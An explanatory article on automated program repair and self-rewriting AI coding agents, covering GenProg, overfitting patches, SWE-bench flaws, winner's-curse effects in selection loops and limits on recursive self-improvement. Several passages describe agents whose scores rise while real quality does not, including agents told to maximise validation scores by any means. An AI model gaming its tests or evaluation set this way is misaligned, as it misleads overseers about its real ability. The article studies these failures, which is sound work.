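# Automated program repair and the limits of AI systems that improve their own code

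## How programs repair and improve code, including their own

Automated program repair is a branch of software engineering in which one program changes another's source code to remove a bug. Genetic improvement, a related field, automatically searches for changes that make existing software faster, smaller or otherwise better. Both use a loop of proposing a change, checking the result and keeping the change if it passes. Some AI coding agents now run this loop on their own code, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025. The process is recursive self-improvement if the changes also make the system better at finding further changes. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive self-improvement.

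Repair researchers have spent more than fifteen years finding out how the loop of changing code and deciding which changes to keep goes wrong. Their results are relevant to agents that rewrite themselves, but how directly they apply is a separate question. A 2009 tool that rearranged lines of C code decides which changes to keep in the same way as a language model, but has little else in common with one.

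The check is nearly always a test suite, the collection of tests that a project's developers have built up. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with an expected value. In *Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury (2019) explain that a failing test shows the bug, and the passing tests show behaviour that should stay as it is. Hardly any software has a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, so the suite stands in for one. Researchers use the term "oracle" for anything that decides whether an output is right, such as a test's expected value or a person reading the output.

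### GenProg, step by step

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced the best-known repair method, GenProg, and *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) gave the full account. The method works on C programs and needs only the source code, some tests the program passes and at least one it fails.

Suppose a sports federation computes a final mark from a panel of three or more judges, and can leave out the highest mark, the lowest, or both. (The program is invented, and in Python for legibility.)

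```
 1  def final_mark(marks, drop_high, drop_low):
 2      total = sum(marks)
 3      count = len(marks)
 4      if drop_high:
 5          total = total - max(marks)
 6          count = count - 1
 7      if drop_low:
 8          total = total - min(marks)
 9      mean = total / count
10      return mean
```

Line 8 subtracts the lowest mark from the total, but the program doesn't then reduce the count, so the average comes out too low. The program passes the first two of the suite's three tests. It correctly returns 7 for marks of 6, 7 and 8 with nothing left out, and 6 for marks of 5, 7 and 9 without the highest. In the third test, marks of 7, 7 and 7 without the lowest, it returns 4.67 instead of 7.

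GenProg first narrows down where to look by recording which statements each test executes. A statement gets a weight of 1 if only the failing test executes it, or 0.01 if passing tests execute it too. Statements the failing test never executes get 0, and GenProg doesn't change them. In this example, line 8 gets 1, lines 5 and 6 get 0, and the rest get 0.01.

Next, GenProg makes a population of variants (40 in the 2012 experiments) by editing statements at random, with each statement's weight setting its chance of being edited. Each edit is equally likely to delete the statement, insert a copy of another statement after it, or swap it with another statement. The other statement can come from anywhere in the program, including lines with weight 0, but GenProg never writes a new one. This rule is based on the assumption that a program with a mistake in one place often handles a similar situation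 correctly somewhere else.

Then GenProg compiles every variant, runs the tests and computes a score, the fitness:

fitness = 1 × (originally passing tests that the variant passes) + 10 × (originally failing tests that the variant passes)

A variant that does not compile scores 0. The buggy `final_mark` scores 2, and a variant that passes everything scores 12.

GenProg picks 20 of the 40 variants as parents, favouring those with high scores. It pairs them up, cuts both parents' lists of weighted statements at the same point, and swaps everything after the cut. It then mutates and tests again, for at most ten generations, and stops as soon as one variant passes every test. Random search leaves many unnecessary edits, so a last step discards each edit that makes no difference to the test results. The final patches averaged 5.1 lines.

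The breeding may contribute little. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) point out in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that most bugs in GenProg's later benchmark came with a single failing test. For these bugs, the unrepaired program passes every test but one and a repair passes them all, so there are no intermediate scores to guide selection. A rival tool that searched purely at random reportedly found patches faster.

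Still, GenProg's early results were impressive. On 16 C programs totaling 1.25 million lines, 77 percent of trials produced a patch, in about six minutes on average. One of the programs was nullhttpd, a small web server that did not check the length a visitor declared for uploaded data, so a negative number could give an attacker control of the server. A variant that ignored all requests would have passed the security test, but it would have failed a second test that fetched an ordinary page. GenProg's eventual patch sent uploads through another function in the same program that checked the length.

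### Two patches that pass the same tests

For `final_mark`, GenProg's edits can reach both of these patches:

```
copy line 6 after line 8             delete line 8

 7  if drop_low:                      7  if drop_low:
 8      total = total - min(marks)    8      pass
 +      count = count - 1
```

The left patch fixes the arithmetic. The right patch removes the feature, so the program ignores a request to leave out the lowest mark. Both patches give the same result when the input is three identical marks.

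| Marks | Left out | Right answer | Buggy program | Copy line 6 | Delete line 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8 | nothing | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5, 7, 9 | highest | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7, 7, 7 | lowest | 7 | 4.67 | 7 | 7 |
| 4, 8, 9 (not in the suite) | lowest | 8.5 | 5.67 | 8.5 | 7 |

Most of the terms used here come from Qi and colleagues. GenProg is a generate-and-validate system, which means it proposes many candidate patches and keeps one that passes the tests. A plausible patch passes every test used to select it, as both of these patches do. A correct patch does what the program is meant to do on all inputs, including those no test covers, and only the left patch is correct. Smith, Barr and colleagues borrowed the remaining terms from machine learning in their 2015 study, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* The right-hand patch is an overfitting patch, one that fits the selecting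 tests too narrowly. The fourth row of the table is a held-out test, which is used only to judge the patch, not to produce or select it.

GenProg is more likely to generate the wrong patch here than the right one. When it mutates line 8, it deletes the line with probability 1/3. It makes the right insertion with probability 1/3 × 1/9, or 1/27, because it must also pick line 6 from the program's nine statements. Deletion is therefore nine times as likely, and the gap would be far wider in a program with thousands of statements. *Automated Program Repair* describes a more extreme case, in which a "repair" reduced a function for classifying triangles to a list of the tests' inputs and answers, but it adds that overfitting patches more commonly disable or delete code that the tests barely cover.

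It can also be hard to tell a correct patch from an overfitting one. One of GenProg's 16 patches stopped an attack on PHP, the web programming language, by disabling the replacement of single characters in text. Le Goues and colleagues called this acceptable in the circumstances, since many systems have a safe mode that does much the same, but conceded that it could do damage elsewhere. Someone who needed that function would call the patch wrong, and running the tests can't resolve the disagreement because it is about what the program is for.

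### Faster programs, and better editors

Genetic improvement uses the same search to make a working program faster or smaller, or to cut its energy use. It has a better oracle than program repair does, because the original program can supply the right answer for any input. An engineer can compare the old and new versions on as many inputs as the budget allows.

A prominent example is Langdon and Harman's *Optimising Existing Software with Genetic Programming*, in which evolved patches made Bowtie2, a 50,000-line system that matches short DNA sequences against a genome, run 70 times faster on average with output at least as good. The method tailors general software to a particular use, in this case one kind of short sequence from one type of scanner, so the speedup need not hold for other inputs. Comparing the patched program with the original also covers only a sample of possible inputs.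 *The State and Future of Genetic Improvement* (Langdon, Ding and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants at a 2019 workshop objected that no number of tests defines what a program will do in all circumstances, and asked how it should behave on inputs between those tested.

Language models changed the editing step. GenProg edits programs at random, without regard to what the code is for, and most such edits break the program. *Satori-SWE* (2025) describes an evolutionary search that keeps the generations and the scoring but has a language model write each new batch of patches after reading the earlier ones. Models trained in the usual way, only on issues and code, struggled to improve an existing patch. *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement* (2025) reports that many edits from language models are invalid code or have no observable effect.

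Large language models have become the main tool for automated program repair. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) classifies 66 repair systems from January 2022 to April 2026. Some use a model with extra training for repair, some use a carefully designed prompt, and some follow a fixed procedure that calls the model at set points. In agentic systems, the model chooses the next step, such as reading a file, running a test or editing a line. Methods for deciding whether a fix is correct have changed much less, and the survey still lists weak test suites among the field's problems.

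### SWE-bench

Researchers usually evaluate such agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The agent gets the text of an issue, which is a user's report of a fault or a request, and a copy of the project from before the developers dealt with the issue. The agent returns a patch, and the evaluator runs two groups of tests on the patched code. The "fail to pass" tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' own fix, while the "pass to pass" tests pass on both. A task counts as solved if every test in both groups passes, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

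That score measures a whole system, not just a language model. The model runs inside a scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and control flow that make it an agent), which determines which files the model can read and which commands it can run. Dai and colleagues examined ten experimental settings from seven studies on SWE-bench and an older Java benchmark. Half of the settings gave the system the bug's location, and six returned test or tool output so that it could try again. A gap between two published scores may therefore come from the model, the scaffold or the amount of help, and only a controlled comparison can separate these causes.

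Some tests also reject working solutions, which is the opposite problem from overfitting. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explained why the company had stopped using a version of the benchmark that it had itself cleaned up. Its staff audited 27.6 percent of the tasks, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks, or at least 16 percent of the whole set, had tests with this fault. The tasks had also leaked into training data, which raises scores.

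### When the program is the agent itself

A self-rewriting agent has the same parts as a repair tool.

| Part | Repair tool | Self-rewriting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Other people's software, with a bug | The agent's own scaffold |
| Edit | A random deletion, copy or swap; later, a language model's patch | A patch to the scaffold, written by the agent's own model |
| Test | The project's test suite | The score on an evolve set, for example some SWE-bench tasks |
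| Selection | Keep a variant that passes everything | An acceptance gate, the rule that decides if the new version replaces the old |

The evolve set is the collection of tasks whose scores determine which version of an agent is kept. When an agent fixes a single SWE-bench issue, the hidden tests are held-out tests. Once the total score is used to choose between two versions of the agent, the same tests become selection tests, even though neither version has read them. An agent can therefore overfit to tests it has not seen if enough of its ancestors were kept or discarded based on their results.

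The agent has some advantages. Its model can take some account of what the code is for, and a score over a hundred tasks lets selection favour gradual improvements, which GenProg's scoring did not. But the same agent can solve different tasks from one run to the next, so a new version may pass the gate by luck. The old version also cannot serve as the oracle, as the original Bowtie2 could, because the new version is meant to succeed where the old one failed.

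GenProg patched web servers but never its own code, whereas an agent that modifies itself uses each accepted patch when it writes the next one. The 2019 workshop raised the related question of whether genetic improvement can maintain code it has already modified. In 2026, Wu and colleagues reported that systems retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them, but the evidence did not show that improvement reliably accelerates.

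How well the lessons of program repair apply to a self-improving system depends on what the system changes. The comparison is closest for the scaffold, which is ordinary source code, because a new version runs at once and a person can read the patch. Training code, the software that produces a model, is also source code, and models already write much of the code at AI laboratories. But the full effect of a change to training code appears only after someone has trained a model with it, so each check is slow and expensive. A system changes the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model, through further training, perhaps on data it has generated itself, rather than by editing statements, so there is no patch to read. The findings of repair research about imperfect checks may well apply to weights, since training also rewards whatever scores well, but its findings about source code edits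 probably do not.

### Four predictions

If self-rewriting agents behave like repair tools, four things should follow.

1. Scores on the selecting tasks overstate real gains. Selection by score picks up narrow and lucky changes along with good ones. In the experiments of Smith and colleagues, the median GenProg patch passed all the selecting tests, as it had to, and 75 percent of the held-out ones. An agent whose gains carried over in full to fresh tasks, round after round, would count against this.

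2. The better a program already is, the more likely an accepted change harms it. Suppose a program handles 90 percent of cases correctly and a patch disturbs some untested behaviour at random. Nine times out of ten, that behaviour was right before. Smith and colleagues did find that GenProg and a second tool tended to break more than they fixed in programs that already passed most of their tests. However, the harm grew with the quality of the program only for the second tool, and GenProg's trend ran slightly the other way. Of the four predictions, this one starts with the weakest support.

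3. Gains shrink while the set of reachable changes stays fixed. Qi and colleagues cite a later tool with a richer set of edits, which had correct patches within reach for 20 of 105 bugs. GenProg's edits could reach only 3 of those patches, and longer searching would not have added a fourth. The condition matters a great deal here, because an agent that writes itself a new tool may enlarge the set, and the hope for recursive self-improvement is that it keeps doing so.

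4. The quality of the checks sets the ceiling. Some of the tests behind GenProg's published results checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, so patches with wrong output got through. Qi and colleagues repaired those tests, added new ones that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It found no patches at all. Stronger checks kept the wrong changes out, but they could not supply right ones. For a self-rewriting agent, the ceiling would lie where the evolve set stops separating better versions from worse ones. Past that point the score could go on rising without the agent getting any better.

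## What theory says about selecting code by imperfect tests

Short calculations give reasons to expect each of the four predicted effects and show roughly how large they would be. These calculations rest on simple assumptions, such as independent attempts, that often don't hold for real repair tools and agents.

### The share of passing patches that are correct

Suppose a share p of the patches that a tool proposes is correct. Correct patches always pass the tests, and a wrong patch passes with probability a. Then a share p of all proposals passes and is right, while a share a(1 − p) passes and is wrong, so

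share of plausible patches that are correct = p / (p + a(1 − p))

If a tool proposes 10,000 patches, of which 1 percent are correct, and the tests let through every correct patch and 5 percent of the wrong ones, then 100 correct patches and 495 wrong ones pass. Only 17 percent of the patches that pass are correct. If the tests let through just 0.5 percent of wrong patches, that share rises to 67 percent. Improving the tool so that 10 percent of its proposals are correct has about the same effect, raising the share to 69 percent with the original tests.

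The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact chance of ending up with a correct answer after N independent attempts at one task, when the tool picks at random among the attempts that pass. It is the share above multiplied by the chance that anything passes at all:

chance of a correct result = share × (1 − (1 − q)^N), where q = p + a(1 − p)

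With p = 1 percent and a = 5 percent, this gives:

| Attempts | At least one attempt is correct | At least one attempt passes | Selected patch is correct | Selected patch is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 46% | 8% | 38% |
| 50 | 39% | 95% | 16% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.8% | 17% | 83% |

After 100 attempts, the tool has probably produced a correct patch but will most likely deliver a wrong one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains the same gap for language models in general. The chance that at least one attempt is right depends only on what the model can produce, while the accuracy of the delivered answer also depends on the method used to select it.

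Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how much repeated attempts can help a weak model. They used two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They selected programs with the original tests, then judged them with much larger test suites that other researchers had added later. Many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, even with unlimited attempts.

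More attempts can lower the share of accepted programs that are correct, because tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to the results of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on HumanEval. In the fitted model, 58 percent of tasks are easy, Llama solves 87 percent of easy tasks and 13 percent of hard ones on each attempt, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. Under these assumptions, a program that passes on the first attempt has an 84 percent chance of being correct. A failed attempt suggests that the task is hard, so the chance falls to 58 percent for a program that first passes on the second attempt and 42 percent on the third. If a bug does as much harm as a working program does good, it is better to stop after two attempts, even if attempts are free. In the experiments, which counted the harm of a bug as four times the benefit of a working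 program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared.

The probability a also depends on who writes the code. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of the wrong programs by GPT-4o. Presumably stronger models make subtler mistakes. Their passing programs can still be more reliable overall, because p rises too. If p went from 10 to 85 percent while a went from 1.5 to 31 percent, the share of passing programs that are correct would go from 88 to 95 percent. Still, an agent that improves against a fixed test suite may find that the suite catches fewer and fewer of its mistakes. (Iyengar compared different models, not successive versions of one agent, so this is an extrapolation.)

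In theory, adding a second check should help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. If each check passes 5 percent of wrong patches, only 0.25 percent pass both, and the share of correct patches among those that pass rises from 17 to 80 percent. In practice, checks tend to miss the same errors. Iyengar examined eight language models judging answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one made results slightly worse, raising the acceptance of wrong answers by 5 percent and of right answers by 3 percent. On a set of science questions, however, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved results.

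The formula also assumes that tests never reject a correct patch, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench found that some do. If correct patches passed only half the time, the 17 percent would drop to 9 percent. A strict check is especially harmful when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data on a SWE-bench agent, discarding an issue's only patch when a language model rated it unlikely to be correct reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

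Imperfect tests may do less damage when developers use them to train models, by rewarding programs that pass, than when they use them to select code. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that the outcome of training depends on whether correct programs pass more often than wrong ones. If so, each round shifts the model towards correct programs, and mistaken rewards only slow this shift. Training then raises p from round to round, while selection leaves it unchanged.

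The experiments in *Rate or Fate?* added errors to the rewards artificially. Real test suites make more consistent errors. A wrong program that passes once will usually pass every time, so the reward does not discourage it during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined naturally weak test suites. Training did not make wrong programs that pass the tests more common in any of three model families, but their share drifted down in only one. Close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs.

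### How harm accumulates

An agent that rewrites itself accepts one change after another, and a bad change stays in the code that writes the next one. If each accepted change does harm with probability h, independently of the others, and nothing repairs the harm, then n changes leave the program unharmed with probability

(1 − h)^n

If each change independently has a 2 percent chance, h, of harming the code, the code has a 36 percent chance of being unharmed after 50 changes. That chance falls below 50 percent at the 35th change. To keep it at 95 percent over 50 changes, h would have to be about 0.1 percent.

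Whether 2 percent is realistic depends on the system and on what counts as harm. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) had a coding agent revise its own patches to 55 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. At most 2.9 percent of the rounds of revision made a patch worse. But they measured this with the projects' tests, so they did not count any damage that those tests don't cover.

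Later changes can undo earlier harm, which limits how much accumulates. Suppose each later change removes any given harm with probability r. The expected number of harms then levels off near h/r, whereas without repair it grows as h × n. With h = 2 percent and r = 10 percent, it levels off near 0.2. Without repair, the program would have on average one harm after 50 changes and ten after 500.

The value of r depends on whether the evolve set measures what a change breaks. If it does, the score drops and selection favours a version that restores the behaviour. An engineer can also go back to an earlier version. If no task exercises the damaged behaviour, selection doesn't favour a fix, and r is close to zero because any repair would be accidental. Such damage is also the most likely to get past the acceptance gate, so an estimate of r from visible regressions would be too high for invisible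 ones.

"Unharmed" is also a demanding standard, since a program with a few new faults can still be better overall. At h = 2 percent, the average harm would have to be 49 times the average benefit to cancel out the progress. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly modify a machine-learning program and tested several rules for accepting its changes. Under some rules, up to 20.7 percent of accepted changes brought no true improvement. These mistakes seem to have had little effect on the final result, because a stricter rule that made none of them finished at about the same level.

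### Gains that come from luck

Suppose an agent writes 50 new versions of itself, each of which, like the original, solves any given task with probability 50 percent. It scores them all on 100 tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 61 percent, an apparent gain of 11 points, but its expected score on new tasks is still 50 percent.

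Adding tasks reduces the illusory gain slowly, and it takes 400 tasks to halve it. Trying fewer versions helps even less than one might expect, since the best of four equally good versions still appears to gain 5 points.

Real versions of one agent are not independent, because they share most of their code and tend to fail on the same tasks. Only tasks on which two versions get different results can create a false difference between them. If any two versions disagree on a share d of the m tasks, the illusory gain is roughly

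c × √(d / 2m)

where c is 2.25 for 50 versions and 1.03 for four. Independent versions with a 50 percent pass rate disagree on half the tasks, which gives the 11 points. If they disagree on only 10 percent of tasks, the gain from luck falls to 5 points.

When versions differ in true ability, part of the top scorer's lead over the average is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives that proportion as s² / (s² + e²), where s is the spread of the versions' true abilities and e is the spread due to noise. If both are 5 points, the top scorer among 50 versions scores about 16 points above the average, and half of that lead is real. As an agent's proposals become more alike in quality, s shrinks and luck accounts for a larger share of the apparent gain.

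A loop can even get steadily worse while every accepted change appears to be a gain. Suppose every proposal is truly 1 point worse than the current version, the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the agent makes four proposals per round. At least one proposal looks better than the current version in 87 percent of rounds. If the agent accepts the best-looking proposal in each of those rounds, it loses almost a point per round on average, while its log records only gains. Hu and Tang derive this result for the case in which every round uses fresh tasks.

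They also ran loops in which small language models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, scoring four rewrites per round on the same small set of questions. The instructions were ordinary text, so the results apply to source code only by analogy. The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instruction was a single sentence. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the version they were meant to replace. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the score on the 16 selection questions rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error of no change.

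An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean a worse final product, though. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, an existing tool that improves instructions by evolutionary search. A small question set allowed far more search on the same budget. GEPA's true gains were no lower with 16 questions than with 256, although its reported gains were much less trustworthy with 16.

### Why reusing the same tasks makes it worse

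Most self-rewriting agents use the same evolve set in every round because good tasks are expensive. A version accepted by luck therefore keeps its inflated score, whereas with new tasks each round, that luck would not carry over. Hu and Tang point out that this can be a safeguard, because later candidates have to beat the inflated score, but it may also block real improvements.

The larger problem is that the agent proposes new changes in response to earlier scores, so the candidates come to depend on the tasks. A crude attack on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions shows how much this can matter. The attacker submits 100 sets of random answers, reverses all the answers in any set that scored below 50 percent, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The majority answers will score about 79 percent on that test and 50 percent on any other. Picking the best of the 100 random sets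 would have given only about 62 percent on the same test. Merging many small edits, each kept because the score went up slightly, has a similar effect, even if the agent isn't deliberately exploiting the test.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores. The worst-case error of the best score grows with the square root of log k for k models chosen in advance, but with the square root of k if entrants can respond to each score. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions therefore multiplies the error by about 1.4 in the first case and by 10 in the second. They propose announcing a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best, so that entrants learn less about the test.

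Restricting the feedback does not remove the problem entirely, because every decision to accept or reject a change reveals something about the tasks. Sun and colleagues handle this by counting every history of decisions that could have occurred. The number of possible histories grows quickly, and the evidence for each new change has to be stronger to make up for it. Take 2,000 tasks, eight candidates per round, versions that disagree on 10 percent of tasks, and a 5 percent risk of ever accepting a false improvement. By their formula, the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect is 2.7 points in the first round. By round 50, after five accepted changes, it is 6.5 points. So the detectable gain grows at the same time as the available gains are likely to shrink. (How acceptance gates of this kind perform is a matter for the trials described later.)

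These are worst cases, and results in practice have often been better. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the real competition they examined. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) suggests this is because successful strategies in machine learning tend to have short descriptions. There are relatively few short descriptions, so a strategy that has one can't contain much accidental detail about the test set.

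They checked this with AI agents that searched for good models on eight datasets. A second agent received the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It largely matched the performance the first agent reached after many rounds of feedback. When the researchers instead gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents overfit. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on the validation data was more than 10 percent better than on held-out data. These false gains disappeared when another agent worked from the short summary.

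It is unclear how far this should reassure us about self-rewriting agents. An improvement with a short description, such as "run the tests before submitting", should carry over to new tasks. But the worst-case theory seems a better guide for a scaffold that has accumulated hundreds of special cases over many rounds, because such a scaffold has no short description.

### Gains with a finite sum

If each gain is a constant fraction r of the one before, the total is finite:

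g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r), for r below 1

A first gain of 10 points with r = 0.8 leads to a total of 50 points, about 90 percent of which arrives in the first ten rounds. But shrinking gains do not guarantee a limit on the total. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, yet their sum grows without bound.

The extreme case is a compiler that compiles itself. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and an optimising compiler produces machine code that runs faster. When it compiles its own source code, the result is a faster compiler. But the faster compiler only finds the same optimisations more quickly, so compiling the source again yields the same machine code and no further speedup. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to buying a single bond. By contrast, an investor who starts with $100,000 at 5 percent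 interest and reinvests 80 percent of the interest gets exponential growth, because each gain produces further gains.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, another essay from the same year, Yudkowsky argued that a process capable of improving other processes, when turned on itself, should either flatline or take off explosively, and that steady progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely. This makes sense if r is constant, since only values very close to 1 give steady growth. But r could change. Each improvement might make an agent better at research while the remaining improvements get harder to find, and the argument does not rule out that these two effects could roughly balance for a long time.

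Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues replace the constant fraction with a more general condition. If quality has a fixed maximum and every round improves it, the total gain can't exceed the distance to that maximum, so the gain per round must shrink towards zero. This holds as long as the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed. If that set keeps growing, the maximum may rise too, and the gains don't have to shrink.

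The set of patches an agent can attempt might grow without any change to its language model. In one example, an agent writes a script that lets it run tests in isolation and keeps the script for later rounds. It can then attempt patches that it previously had no way to check. GenProg could not expand its set this way because its three kinds of edit stayed fixed. Running more agents in parallel does not expand the set either, since choosing the best of their answers reaches the best agent's limit sooner but does not exceed it.

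There are two qualifications. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a model with frozen weights has some ceiling, whatever tools it builds, so a better scaffold would only delay reaching it. Also, the set must grow for gains to last, but growth alone is not enough, because an agent can keep adding tools that are less and less useful.

A benchmark score also cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains on it must eventually shrink even if the agent's abilities are growing explosively. A flattening curve therefore can't show whether those abilities are levelling off too. Finding out would require harder tasks or a measure without a maximum.

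The data so far are consistent with a limit but don't establish one. In the SWE-bench Lite experiment, the average share of tests passed, counting each task's best patch so far, rose in every round after the first. For Claude Sonnet, the stronger of two models, the gains were 15.6, 6.8 and 2.9 points. Each later gain was about 43 percent of the one before, and if that continued, all future rounds together would add only about 2 more points. The weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gained 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3 points, which doesn't look like a decline by a constant fraction. Part of the decline for both models is an artefact, because solved tasks could gain nothing more and the remaining tasks were harder.

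The same team studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company and found that the amount of code changed tended to fall from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools showed a similar decline. People generally write a lot at first and polish later, which can explain the pattern without assuming a fixed set of reachable changes.

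Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that could decide the matter. It would give the same model four scaffolds in turn: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. Every version would work through the same tasks for the same number of rounds, without stopping early. The researchers would measure the gain per round and the share of tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. If richer scaffolds made new tasks solvable, the reachable set would have grown with the model unchanged, but if that share stayed flat, the hypothesis would be wrong, at least for these scaffolds.

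### What Rice's theorem forbids

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is correct. Such an algorithm would eliminate most of these problems. The same limit applies to any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks, that some programs have and others lack.

The `final_mark` program from the previous section can illustrate the proof. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program computes final marks correctly. Given any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then computes the final mark correctly. The new program is correct if P finishes, but never returns a mark if P runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether any program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing had already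 proved that no algorithm solves it.

The theorem rules out a single method that always gives an answer, is never wrong and works on all programs. A checker can still be reliable if it sometimes answers "don't know" or accepts only programs written in a restricted style. It is also possible to prove things about particular programs, and `final_mark` is an easy case. With the patch that copies line 6 after line 8, the program can drop the highest mark, the lowest, both or neither. In each case, it subtracts exactly the marks it should leave out and reduces the count by the number of marks dropped. With at least three marks, the count never reaches zero. So the patch is correct for every permitted input (ignoring rounding errors), including the infinitely many that will never be tested. The marks 4, 8 and 9 are enough to prove that the patch that deletes line 8 is wrong.

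Unlike a universal checker, a self-rewriting agent can reject any change it cannot prove correct. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design discussed later, rewrites itself only after finding a proof that the rewrite is beneficial. It therefore rejects good changes whose proofs it cannot find. It also needs a precise specification of what counts as correct or beneficial. One sentence is enough to specify `final_mark`, but nobody has written such a specification for a coding agent.

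## Controlled experiments with tests the repair tool never saw

Measuring how often a patch that passes its tests is still wrong requires two independent test suites, one for selecting patches and one for judging them. Few programs come with two good suites, so the first large experiment of this kind used programs that students had written for homework.

### Student programs

Smith and colleagues assembled IntroClass, a collection of 998 buggy programs that students had submitted in a beginners' course at the University of California, Davis. It covers six exercises, such as finding the median of three numbers or counting syllables, and the instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long. Each exercise has two test suites. The instructor wrote one, of six to nine tests, from the text of the assignment. The other, of six to ten tests, came mostly from KLEE, a tool that analyses a program and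 generates inputs that reach every branch.

The researchers ran GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, a tool that tries single random edits, on the 778 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. They gave the tools a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructor's suite and made 20 attempts per program with each portion, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg found a patch that passed the tests it was given in 26 percent of attempts and for 60 percent of the programs. The median patch from either tool passed 75 percent of the held-out KLEE tests, and the mean was 69 percent for GenProg and 72 percent for TrpAutoRepair.

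One student's median program returned nothing if the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg used KLEE's six tests to select a patch, and the instructor's seven tests were held out. Only one of KLEE's tests, with the input 2, 0, 1, has a second number smaller than the first, and its median is the third number. GenProg's first patch therefore passed KLEE's tests even though it returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. A run with a different random seed produced a second patch, which returns the third number only if neither of the others is the median.

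| Input | Used for | Median | Student's program | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | selection | 1 | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | judging | 6 | nothing | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | judging | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8, 6, 2 | judging | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The first patch fixed one held-out test and broke two, leaving the program worse. The second patch is correct for every input. (If two of the three numbers are equal, the repeated one is the median, so the program handles equal numbers correctly, although Smith and colleagues call this handling incorrect.) Both patches passed all the tests used to select patches, and only the random seed determined which one GenProg delivered.

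This kind of damage matters for self-improvement because an agent that rewrites itself starts from a program that mostly works. Both tools tended to break more than they fixed in such programs, based on each program's score on the held-out tests before and after repair.

The evidence for this is stronger for TrpAutoRepair, which did more damage the better the original program was. GenProg's trend line starts below zero, reaches zero for programs that pass 75 percent of the selecting tests, and hardly rises after that. So on the better programs, GenProg broke about as many tests as it fixed. The weaker claim in the paper's abstract, that the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them, fits both tools better. None of these trends explained much of the variation between patches.

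Removing unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches did not reduce overfitting. Running several patched versions of a program and taking the most common answer did not help much either, because the versions were so alike that they tended to be wrong on the same inputs.

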